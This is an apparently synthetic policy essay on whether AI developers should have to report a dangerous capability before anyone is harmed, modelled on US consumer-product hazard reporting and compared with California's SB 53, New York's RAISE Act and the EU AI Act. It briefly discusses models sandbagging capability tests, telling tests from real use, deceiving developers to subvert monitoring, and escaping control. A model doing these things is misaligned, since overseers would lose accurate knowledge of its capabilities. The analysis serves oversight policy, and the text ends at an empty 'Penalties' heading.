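# Product-safety duties to report hazards before injury as models for AI capability reporting

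## Finding a dangerous capability before anyone is hurt

Product-safety laws in the United States and the European Union require companies to report certain hazards before anyone gets hurt. A firm that learns its heater can catch fire has to tell the regulator, even if no heater has burned anyone. Laws on AI incidents are newer, and most require a report only after harm or one of a few listed kinds of event. This leaves a gap, because the companies that train the most capable AI models learn much of what they know about a model's dangers from tests, sometimes months after release, and a test can reveal a serious danger before anyone is harmed.

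Suppose a developer releases a language model in January, after tests that found nothing alarming. In May, its staff retest the model with a newly available tool. They confirm that the model now gives expert-level help towards a biological weapon, beyond what a person could get from public sources. The company searches its records and finds no misuse.

The developer now has a capability finding, meaning it knows that its model has a dangerous capability (an ability that could materially contribute to severe harm) before any known harm has come from it. Whether it must tell anyone depends on the wording of the law. Many statutes contain a harm requirement, which makes an event reportable only if death, injury or damage has resulted. Under such a statute, the developer probably does not have to report the finding.

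Published test results already come fairly close to this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 language models on a test of laboratory methods and troubleshooting for work with human pathogens. All of them scored between 48.3% and 61%, against 31% for human experts from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Answering such questions is far from helping somebody make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cautions that it remains difficult to judge how far material barriers still hold people back. It also records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help. The developer in the example knows more than those companies did, because it has confirmed that its model gives such help.

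### Why capabilities surface after release

After training has fixed a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, people can still get it to do new things. Researchers call drawing out a model's best performance elicitation, and it continues for as long as anybody has access to the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described several ways it happens. Somebody finds a better prompt. An early example was adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data for a particular task. Users discover behaviour that the developer never saw, in one case years after the model came out.

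The gains from tools can be very large. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use tools and reason in steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that on certain multi-step tasks, the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which reports METR's result, concludes that if a capability claim does not describe the elicitation behind it, it is a claim about one testing set-up. In the example, the developer's reassuring tests in January and its alarming one in May can therefore both be accurate, and a useful report to an authority would have to name the tool.

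More testing before release would catch some of this, but not all of it, because there is always some further way to improve a model's performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore treats the right amount of elicitation as an open question. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that a measurement of a dangerous capability is a lower bound, and that rules tied to large training runs miss later improvements that need little computing power, as in the example, where nobody trains anything between January and May. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

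The person who discovers a dangerous capability may not work for the developer. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system in the United States, recommends that developers set up procedures for receiving reports from independent researchers, based on software companies' policies for reports of security holes.

A mild real case comes from OpenAI, which released GPT-5 in August 2025 and on 16 December published the results of a laboratory test built with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure, human scientists carried them out and returned the data, and the procedure became far more efficient over several rounds. OpenAI credited the fixed routine it had put around the model with helping to reveal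 the ability. The company had deliberately chosen a benign task with a narrow scope, and no misuse was involved, but it still wrote that the results "may have implications for biosecurity".

This is weak evidence about weapons, since the procedure was harmless and trained scientists did the work. But the events happened in the same order as in the example. The model was released, and then a new kind of test produced information about it that could not have been considered at release. OpenAI did not say when it first saw the result, so the public knows only the publication date. A legal deadline would probably run from the earlier date.

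### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The most widely shared vocabulary for such events comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, its experts and member governments deliberated for over 18 months and based their definitions on the difference between actual and potential harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident,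 and so to any of the same harms.

If somebody follows the model's advice and people fall ill, that is an incident, even if the user intended harm, because the OECD counts deliberate misuse as use. If the police arrest the same person a day earlier, that is a near miss, which the OECD classes as a hazard. The retest in May involved no known plot or near miss, but it revealed a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. That circumstance is also a hazard, and presumably a "serious AI hazard", the OECD's term for one where the plausible harm includes a death. Perset and Aranda add that a hazard can lie in a system's design, training or operating context, and can arise at any stage of the system's life. This fits the example, where the model has stayed the same but the tools around it have changed.

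Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for events that caused or could have caused harm, including near misses. They found no consensus on the word's meaning as of July 2025. A developer therefore cannot tell from the title of an "incident reporting" law whether somebody must be hurt before a report is required. Even a law that covers near misses may leave out a laboratory test result, because a near miss is still an event in the world.

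The OECD's definitions place no duty on anyone. Each jurisdiction decides which incidents and hazards to cover, and how bad a "serious" one must be. The OECD runs a public monitor of both, but its entries come from news articles, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A company's internal finding cannot appear there unless the company publishes it, someone leaks it, or a law requires a report.

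### The parts of a reporting duty

Any law of that kind has to settle eight matters:

- Who reports: the law names the companies or people under the duty, such as the developer of a model or a business that offers it to customers.
- What they report: the law describes a trigger, the fact or event that, once known, starts the duty.
- How severe it must be: a threshold, often a number of deaths or a sum of money, keeps small matters out.
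- The knowledge standard: this fixes how sure a company must be before the duty applies, and "reason to believe" is a lower bar than certainty.
- The reporting deadline: the company has a set time between meeting the knowledge standard and filing the report.
- The recipient: some agency has to receive the report and have the staff to understand it.
- Confidentiality: the law decides who else may read the report, a delicate point when the contents could guide an attacker.
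- The penalty: the law sets what a company pays for reporting late or staying silent.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets values for several of these. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, and a violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules. These deadlines and penalties would apply to the finding in May only if the trigger for reporting covered it, and California's trigger mostly covers events that have already injured someone.

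The parts also depend on one another. A company that must report a bare suspicion within a day will send many weak reports. If the law instead lets the company wait until it is certain, it can keep testing for months without missing even a short deadline.

### What an early report is for, and the main doubt

The argument for reporting a dangerous capability before it injures anyone is that this gives others time to act. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that people who discover a worrying capability send the evidence to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them. The aim is to give defenders as long as possible before the information becomes public. In that time, governments could assess the danger and secure whatever is vulnerable, AI companies could limit the immediate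 risk, and firms that rent out computing power could tighten their own security.

In the example, the developer can restrict its own model in May without telling anybody. It has much less power over other companies' models, which may give the same help once somebody connects them to the same tool. If one of those companies has published its model's weights, nobody can recall them, so outside defences matter more. A report is also a modest response to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. It gives an agency more information without committing it to any action.

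Information about a capability can lead a government to act. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model amid reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, this prompted the White House to explore government review of the most capable systems before release, although the order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme. On 12 June the government also issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another model, Fable. A developer that expects such consequences has a reason to keep a finding to itself or to avoid running the test. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists these disincentives among the main gaps in the present system.

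The main doubt about applying this approach to AI is that the reporting duty in the US Consumer Product Safety Act arises mainly from a defect or a broken safety rule, and a dangerous capability may be neither. Unlike a heater that catches fire, a model that gives expert answers in biology is working as its developer hoped. Any harm depends on a user who wants to cause it and can get the materials, and the same ability may help people defend against attacks.

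If the trigger were simply a score above that of human experts, the pathogen test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* would have produced 13 reports from 13 models, and an agency would have learned very little from them. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* independently complained that current definitions of dual-use capabilities are too vague. The paper expects this vagueness to lead some companies to report too much for fear of liability, and others to report too little because they are unsure that legal protections cover what they send.

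The doubt is somewhat weaker when applied to the decision to release the model rather than to the model's ability. In January, the developer chose safeguards for a model it believed was less capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes almost exactly this situation, warning that a technique discovered later may reveal that a model was released without sufficient safeguards. A mismatch between a product's capabilities and its safeguards looks much more like a fault than expertise in biology does. However, this reasoning does not cover a developer that knew about the capability in January and judged its safeguards good enough. That developer has discovered no mismatch in May, though the danger to the public may be just as great.

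## How enacted AI laws define a reportable incident

California's law is the best one to test against the example, because it is already in force. SB 53, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, took effect on 1 January 2026, as CalMatters (2025) reported. It requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models, and section 22757.11(d) of the state's Business and Professions Code defines the term. The text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

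- Weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Catastrophic harm: harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: the developer loses control of the model, causing death or bodily injury.
- Deception: the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

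Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

### The example under California's definition

In the example, the developer finds out in May, four months after release, that its model gives expert-level help towards making a biological weapon. No one has been injured. The weights have not been stolen, since no one has accessed them without permission, and the developer has not lost control of the model, which did what its testers asked.

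SB 53's catastrophic-harm category covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

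The finding in May matches the item on weapons almost word for word. The statute excludes information that anyone can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, but the developer has confirmed that the model's help goes beyond public sources. The developer could still argue that the risk is not "material", perhaps because its safeguards stop ordinary users from getting that help. If the safeguards are weak, that argument is poor, and the developer has found a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

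SB 53 requires a developer to report harm from a catastrophic risk once the risk has materialised, but not the risk itself.

The statute is unclear about how much harm must occur. Suppose an attacker uses the model's advice and injures ten people. The developer could argue that a risk of more than 50 casualties has not materialised. The state could answer that the risk was already catastrophic before the attack and that the statute requires only "harm" resulting from it. The state's reading seems to me the more sensible policy, but both readings fit the statute's wording, and neither would cover a test result.

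The deception category does not require harm, but the model deceived nobody in May. The result could change if the January tests had found nothing because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The statute exempts only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and a biology test is not designed to do that. A regulator could therefore argue that the model had subverted the developer's monitoring, although it is debatable whether a capability test counts as "controls or monitoring". If that argument succeeded, the developer would have to report the concealment. If the model had answered honestly in both months and only the tools had improved, the same dangerous capability would go unreported.

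### The 24-hour rule

California usually gives companies 15 days to report, but only 24 hours when danger is imminent. According to CalMatters, the 24-hour deadline applies if companies believe "a risk" poses an imminent threat of death or injury. The finding in May might qualify under that description.

The statute is narrower. In the text on Counsel Stack, the 24-hour duty applies only when a "critical safety incident" threatens imminent death or serious injury. Since most categories of critical safety incident already require harm, the rule mainly speeds up reports of incidents that have hurt someone and may hurt others.

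Suppose that in May the developer also discovers that a customer has used the model to make a pathogen and plans to release it within days. Nobody is ill yet, nobody has stolen the weights, and the model has not deceived its developer. On a literal reading, SB 53 would not require the developer to report this, either within 24 hours or later.

The bill's supporters seem to have expected otherwise. When the Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill in July 2025, Wiener's examples of critical safety incidents included biological weapon threats enabled by a model, according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters. The committee's staff gave the similar example of a developer detecting that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon in their analysis of the September text. A court might give weight to such statements, but it would have to reconcile them with a definition that requires "harm".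 Even if a court read the definition generously enough to cover a weapon that somebody had made, the retest in May involves no weapon and no plot.

### Who may report when the company need not

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, but no injury need have occurred. The person who ran the test in May might therefore be free to tell the Attorney General about it, even though the company has no duty to tell anyone.

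The company could volunteer the information, but the state's reporting channel is poorly suited to it. A report must give the date of the critical safety incident and explain why it qualifies as one, and a capability finding does not qualify. A voluntary report might also not stay confidential. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law, but it is doubtful that this exemption would cover a report about something else. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might protect it, but a company with sensitive biological test results would want more certainty.

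### How California considered a capability trigger and dropped it

Before SB 53, Wiener wrote SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose final report of June 2025 recommended that developers report adverse events. The report cited other industries, where such reporting informs governments about near misses and "other unforeseen hazards" as well as injuries.

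The bill's text of 8 July 2025 was broader than the eventual law. As the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) records, a developer would have had to report unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control counted if it caused only financial damage. The bill also defined "dangerous capability" separately, as a model's capacity to do any of four things:

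- give expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- conduct a cyberattack or assist in one
- engage, with limited human intervention, in conduct that would be extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The developer's finding in May would have met this definition, but it would not have been reportable under the 8 July text because discovering a dangerous capability was not itself an incident. The text used "dangerous capability" only to help define catastrophic risk.

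The committee's amendments, which Wiener accepted for the hearing on 16 July, changed that. They required each large developer to publish the thresholds it used to judge whether a model had a dangerous capability or posed a catastrophic risk, and to say what it would do when a model reached one. They also added a fifth kind of critical safety incident: "Attaining a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold", as defined in the developer's own protocol, "for the first time".

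The committee's staff drew on what companies were already publishing. Google had said that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that later versions might reach the level Google considered critical. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Both companies based these statements on tests, before any harm had occurred. The amendment would have turned part of this practice into a duty to inform the Attorney General.

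In the example, the developer would have had to file a report within 15 days of its discovery in May, even if nobody had been hurt, provided that its protocol set a threshold for help with biological weapons and the model had reached it. In that case, the 24-hour rule could also have applied, but only if the developer found an imminent danger.

One weakness of the amendment was that each developer would have set its own thresholds, so a developer that wanted to avoid reports could have set them high or described them vaguely. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, treated self-definition as the basis of the bill. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), she said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to publish and follow them. Publication would at least have let outsiders notice a threshold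 that no model could reach.

The words "for the first time" were also ambiguous. They could mean the first time each model reached a threshold, or the first time any of the developer's models did. On the second reading, a company that had reported one model would not have to report its successor, even if the successor were far more widely available.

The committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote, and the Assembly amended it the next day. The 17 July version evidently kept at least the thresholds, since the August analysis by the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) describes a developer's duty to state what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

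By 5 September the fifth category was gone. It may have disappeared slightly earlier, because a floor analysis of the 2 September text, from the California Legislature (2025), describes the duty as covering incidents "that have materialized" through the use of a model. The 5 September text also added harm requirements to other categories, as this comparison shows:

| Event | Text of 8 July | Amendments agreed for 16 July | Enacted text |
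| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to weights | Reportable without harm | No change | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable; the risk must be of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Casualty figure lowered to 50 | Reportable, with the figure of 50 |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Wording on property damage revised | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
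| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | No change | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| First reaching a capability threshold | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |

The enacted law also dropped the separate definition of "dangerous capability" and moved a revised list of the capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. The July definition included a model that could "assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted list covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that finds security holes for a human attacker may therefore pose no catastrophic risk under California's definition, however much damage the attacker could do.

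### Why the definition narrowed

The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) presents the changes as a response to opponents' concerns. One change it lists is the narrowing of certain incident categories to events "that actually result in harm". It does not separately explain why the capability threshold was removed.

The closest objection came from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, which complains in the California Legislature's floor analysis that companies could face liability over guesses about what a model "might enable" rather than anything it had done. The complaint concerned the definition of catastrophic risk, so it is only indirect evidence of why the threshold category was removed. But it is also the main objection to any capability trigger, because a test shows what a model can do under certain conditions,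 and somebody must still judge what people would do with it.

The association's position was not entirely consistent. In the same submission, it argued that the law should cover models based on their capabilities and uses instead of the cost of computing. Somebody would then have to measure capabilities well enough to decide which companies have legal duties, and it is hard to see why measurements that good would be too speculative for a confidential report. An opponent could reply that a coverage rule can use rough measurements because it only sorts companies into groups, whereas a report may lead an agency to act against a particular model.

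Other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the 15-day deadline, arguing that a company may not know all the facts that soon after discovering an incident. The September text partly addresses this objection, since developers can amend a report after filing it. The objection would be stronger for capability findings, because a surprising test result often needs repeating before anyone can rely on it.

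The late changes received little public scrutiny. The committee heard the bill again on 11 September, six days after the Assembly amended it. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Bauer-Kahan limited testimony to two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each. Both houses passed the bill within two days, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.

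This history makes it harder to argue that the enacted definition implicitly covers capability findings, because courts often treat the removal of a provision from a bill as a sign that the legislature did not want it. But it also shows that a capability trigger can be written in one sentence and that a legislative committee was willing to approve one.

The public has no official figures yet on how the narrower definition is working. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the first is due by 1 January 2027. A low count could mean that frontier models have caused little harm of the listed kinds, but it would not measure how many dangerous capabilities developers had found. California's Department of Technology must begin annual reviews of the law's definitions by the same date. It must recommend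 changes to which models and developers the law covers, not to what they must report.

### New York's two versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a "safety incident" more broadly than the law California enacted that autumn. The term covered any known case of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also covered four kinds of event if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of the model.

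The demonstrable evidence of increased risk had to come from a listed event. A developer might have had to report the theft of its model's weights even if nobody had used them. A test can also provide demonstrable evidence before anyone is hurt, but a developer that merely learned something new about its model would have had no listed event to report.

The best argument for treating the example as a reportable incident is control failure. If the staff had tested the model in May with its public safeguards on, and the safeguards had let the dangerous help through, New York could have called that a critical failure of technical controls. The developer might reply that the safeguards worked as designed, but were designed for a less capable model. If the staff had turned the safeguards off for the test, as is common when measuring what a model can do, no control would have failed.

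The 2025 version also started the 72-hour period when a developer learned of a safety incident or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred, so the developer could not wait for certainty. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, penalties under the act's transparency requirements could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

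Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments followed in March 2026. They replaced the term "safety incident" with California's "critical safety incident" and closely followed California's definition. New York kept its shorter deadline, but the deadline would not apply to the finding in May, because a test result with no harm and no deception does not trigger it. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses a version of the same definition.

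Both states also require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and California requires summaries of risk assessments when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. A framework describes general methods, and the summary in the example was due in January, before the May test, so neither serves as a prompt report of a new finding.

### The European Union's AI Act

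The EU's AI Act separates harm from capability more clearly. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The finding in May has led to none of these. Article 52 requires a notice even if no harm has occurred. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once its general-purpose model meets the condition for "high-impact capabilities", or once the provider knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. This notice is closer to a capability report than anything in the state laws, but its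 purpose is to classify the model. The developer in the example would probably have had to notify the Commission before the January release, based on training compute alone. Article 52 would not require a second notice in May, when the developer learned what the model could do.

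## The duty to report under section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act

California's legislature considered making AI developers report a dangerous capability before it hurt anyone, but dropped the idea. The United States already has a comparable duty for consumer goods. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which Congress passed in 1972, requires companies to report certain dangers to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), even if no one has been injured. In its guidance, the CPSC tells companies that have signs of a hazard, but no reports of harm, to send in what they know immediately.

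### The four triggers

The duty applies to companies that make, import, distribute or sell a consumer product, once the product is on the market. It starts when a company "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of four things is true of the product. Congress used similar words in the federal statute on chemicals. The U.S. Code gives the four triggers as follows:

- Safety rules: the product breaks a consumer product safety rule, or a voluntary standard that the Commission has relied on in place of a rule.
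- Other rules: the product breaks any other rule, regulation, standard or ban that the Commission enforces.
- Defect: the product "contains a defect which could create a substantial product hazard".
- Unreasonable risk: the product "creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death".

The company must then "immediately inform" the Commission, unless it actually knows that the Commission already has adequate information.

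Under the two rule-based triggers, a company must report a breach even if it thinks the breach is harmless. These triggers would not cover the finding in May, because no consumer product safety rule deals with what a language model can do.

The defect trigger requires a judgement, but it can be met while much is still in doubt. In this context, a substantial product hazard is a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. Suppose a company sells an electric heater, and one unit overheats in its laboratory. The engineers do not know whether the heater or the test setup is at fault, or whether a fault in the heater would ever start a fire in a home.

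Section 15(b) sets separate standards for whether a product has a defect and whether that defect matters. The evidence only has to "reasonably support" the conclusion that there is a defect, and the defect only has to be one that "could" create a substantial product hazard. That hazard is itself only a risk of injury, so a company may have to report while an actual injury is still several uncertain steps away. If Congress had written "knows that a defect creates a substantial product hazard", the company could have kept quiet until it had settled both questions.

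The unreasonable-risk trigger does not mention a defect, so a company may have to report a product that works as designed. This trigger is otherwise narrower than the defect trigger, because the possible injury must be serious or fatal and the product must be one that "creates" the risk, whereas the defect trigger says "could create".

The CPSC also administers a reporting duty that, unlike section 15(b), requires harm. If a child chokes on a small part from a toy, the company must report it only if the child dies, suffers serious injury, stops breathing for any length of time or is treated by a medical professional. A company that only learns that a part could come loose does not have to report under that rule, but it may well have to report a defect under section 15(b).

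### What the Commission means by a defect

The Act does not define "defect", but the Commission interprets the word in 16 CFR part 1115, most of whose current text dates from 1978. The Commission's interpretation includes at least the dictionary meaning, which is a fault, flaw or irregularity that makes something weak or inadequate or causes it to fail. A product made exactly to specification can also be defective if its design presents a risk of injury. Packaging, warnings and instructions can be defective too.

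Some of the Commission's examples are ordinary malfunctions, such as an appliance whose casing can carry the full voltage of the mains. Two others are more useful for thinking about AI:

- A power tool comes without adequate instructions and warnings. Nobody has reported an injury, but foreseeable use or misuse could cause one, so the tool has a defect.
- A kite contains material that conducts electricity, and it is long enough to tangle in power lines while someone on the ground can still reach it. The material makes the kite beautiful as well as dangerous. The Commission calls this a design defect.

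The Commission then gives a knife as an example of a dangerous product that is not defective. A knife's sharpness can cause serious injury, but it is not a defect, because a knife has to be sharp to work and its usefulness outweighs the risk.

The Commission decides which side of this line a product falls on by considering how useful and necessary the product is, what kind of injury it threatens and who is exposed to the risk. It also considers how obvious the risk is, whether warnings and instructions reduce it, and whether consumers could foreseeably misuse the product. It draws on case law and its own experience as well. The regulation gives these factors no fixed weights, so two careful companies could reach different answers from the same facts. The Commission advises companies in doubt to report. In a long dispute over small, powerful magnets, the Commission itself had to litigate whether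 a product's main attraction can be a defect.

The Commission states that its criteria for a "defect" are meant only for the Consumer Product Safety Act. If the drafters of an AI statute used the word without defining it, those criteria and the kite and knife examples would not automatically apply.

### Substantial risk, and what a report concedes

Once a company has evidence of a defect, it must consider whether the defect could create a substantial risk of injury to the public. Under the statute, that risk can arise from the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products, the severity of the risk, "or otherwise". Because the list uses "or", the CPSC's position is that any one factor may be enough.

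The pattern of a defect means its source and the conditions under which it appears. The number of defective products need not be large, since even one can present a substantial risk if the possible injury is serious or likely. The Commission calls a risk severe on either ground. To judge likelihood, it considers past injuries, reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, and whether children or other vulnerable people are exposed.

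These tests are easy to meet. The Commission writes that most defects could present a substantial product hazard if the public is exposed to many defective units, or if the injury is serious or likely. For a company with a popular product, the main question is therefore usually whether the product has a defect.

A company can expressly deny in its report that the product has a defect, or even that the information was reportable. The Commission's staff then make a preliminary determination, but the Commission ordinarily can order a recall only if it makes a finding after an opportunity for a hearing. According to CPSC guidance, many reports lead to no corrective action because staff conclude that the defect does not create a substantial product hazard.

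The Act sets a low threshold for requiring a company to report to the agency and a much higher one for forcing it to act. Under a similar rule for AI capabilities, a developer could report what its testers saw and explain why it considers the model safe. The agency would get the evidence early, and neither side would have to decide within a day what the evidence means.

### When a company knows, and how long it has

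Under the regulation, the CPSC treats a company as having information once that information reaches any official or employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. Such employees would include a quality-control engineer and the person who ran the biology test in May.

The Commission also treats a company as knowing what it would have learned by taking due care to check complaints and other claims. Suppose an outside researcher had written to the developer in March, describing the new tool and what the model did with it, and nobody had followed up. The Commission could treat the developer as knowing in March whatever a prompt investigation would have revealed. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a developer that received no warning and chose not to retest. The regulation refers in general terms to what a reasonable person in the company's circumstances would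 know, but its details concern information the company has already received.

Information should ordinarily reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting within 5 days. If the company is unsure whether it has anything reportable, it may investigate, usually for no more than 10 days. It must report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports one of the four conclusions. All three periods exclude weekends and holidays.

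Here is how the limits might apply to the heater, in September 2026:

| Date | What happens at the company | The rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 1 September | An engineer sees a heater from the warehouse overheat because its thermostat has stuck. No customer has complained. | The engineer can appreciate what this means, so the Commission treats the company as having the information. |
| Wednesday 9 September | The engineer's note reaches the manager responsible for safety reports. | This is the last of the 5 days. The weekend and Labor Day (7 September) do not count. |
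| Thursday 10 September | The manager cannot tell whether the fault affects one heater or all of them, and orders more tests. | The company has 10 days to investigate. |
| Wednesday 16 September | Three of 20 other heaters fail in the same way, and one scorches a test curtain. | The evidence now reasonably supports the conclusion that there is a reportable defect, so the 24 hours begin. |
| Thursday 17 September | The manager telephones the Commission. | The initial report is due. |
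| Monday 21 September | The company sends a letter confirming the call. | A company that reports orally should confirm it in writing within 48 hours, again leaving out the weekend. |
| Wednesday 23 September | The company is preparing its full report. | The 10 days would have ended here. After this date, the Commission would have presumed that the company knew everything a diligent investigation could have revealed. |

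The timeline assumes that the 5 days and the 10 days run one after the other, which the regulation does not state outright. A cautious company would count both from 1 September and finish investigating by 16 September.

The investigation period does not entitle the company to wait. Once the curtain scorched on 16 September, the company could not use the remaining days to find out exactly how many heaters would fail. The Commission writes that companies should not wait for complete or accurate estimates of the risk before reporting.

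The regulation sets no fixed deadline for the full report, but the report must cover much more. It must give the number of units and who has them, the test results, the company's plans for heaters already sold, and a chronological account starting with the first information that led to the report. An official reading that account would see the note of 1 September and could ask why the telephone call came only on the 17th.

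These rules are a reasonable compromise between prompt and reliable reports. Under Part 1115, a company has a short time to investigate and is then presumed to have done so.

If these rules applied to the finding in May, the developer could repeat a surprising test before reporting it. Ten working days may be too few for some biology evaluations, particularly those that use human volunteers, but a company can take longer if it can show that the extra time is reasonable. The developer in the example has confirmed the capability, so it would have 24 hours to report it, while California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents. However, the CPSC's limits could add up to 16 working days, or a little over three weeks, including the time before confirmation.

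### Limits on publication

According to CPSC guidance, section 6(b)(5) of the Act bars the Commission and its employees from publicly disclosing information that a company has reported under section 15, with four exceptions. They may disclose it if the manufacturer consents, or if the Commission has filed a legal complaint alleging a substantial product hazard, entered into a settlement that provides a remedy, or published a finding about public health or safety.

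Section 6(b)(1) separately requires the Commission to notify a manufacturer before issuing a press release or similar announcement from which the public could readily identify that manufacturer. The Commission must ordinarily give at least 15 days' notice, or less if public health and safety require it.

One passage in Part 1115 seems less protective. Under it, the Commission no longer honours requests to keep the company's name, the product and the nature of the alleged defect from the public once the staff have made a preliminary determination about the hazard. The statute would prevail over the regulation in a conflict, so the statute's four exceptions are the safer guide.

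This secrecy gives companies less reason to fear an early report, but it would work badly for a capability finding for two reasons. The first is that the exceptions to it do not depend on whether the details could help an attacker. When the Commission publishes a defect in a heater, owners can unplug the heater. If an agency published the prompts and the tool the developer used in May, it would give instructions to the people it was worried about.

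The confidentiality limits also keep information from companies that could use it. The CPSC notes that it generally cannot tell a company what others in the supply chain have reported. An AI agency under the same restriction would find it hard to warn developers that their models might have a capability another developer has reported. The early-warning system in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* exists mainly to send such warnings.

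### Penalties

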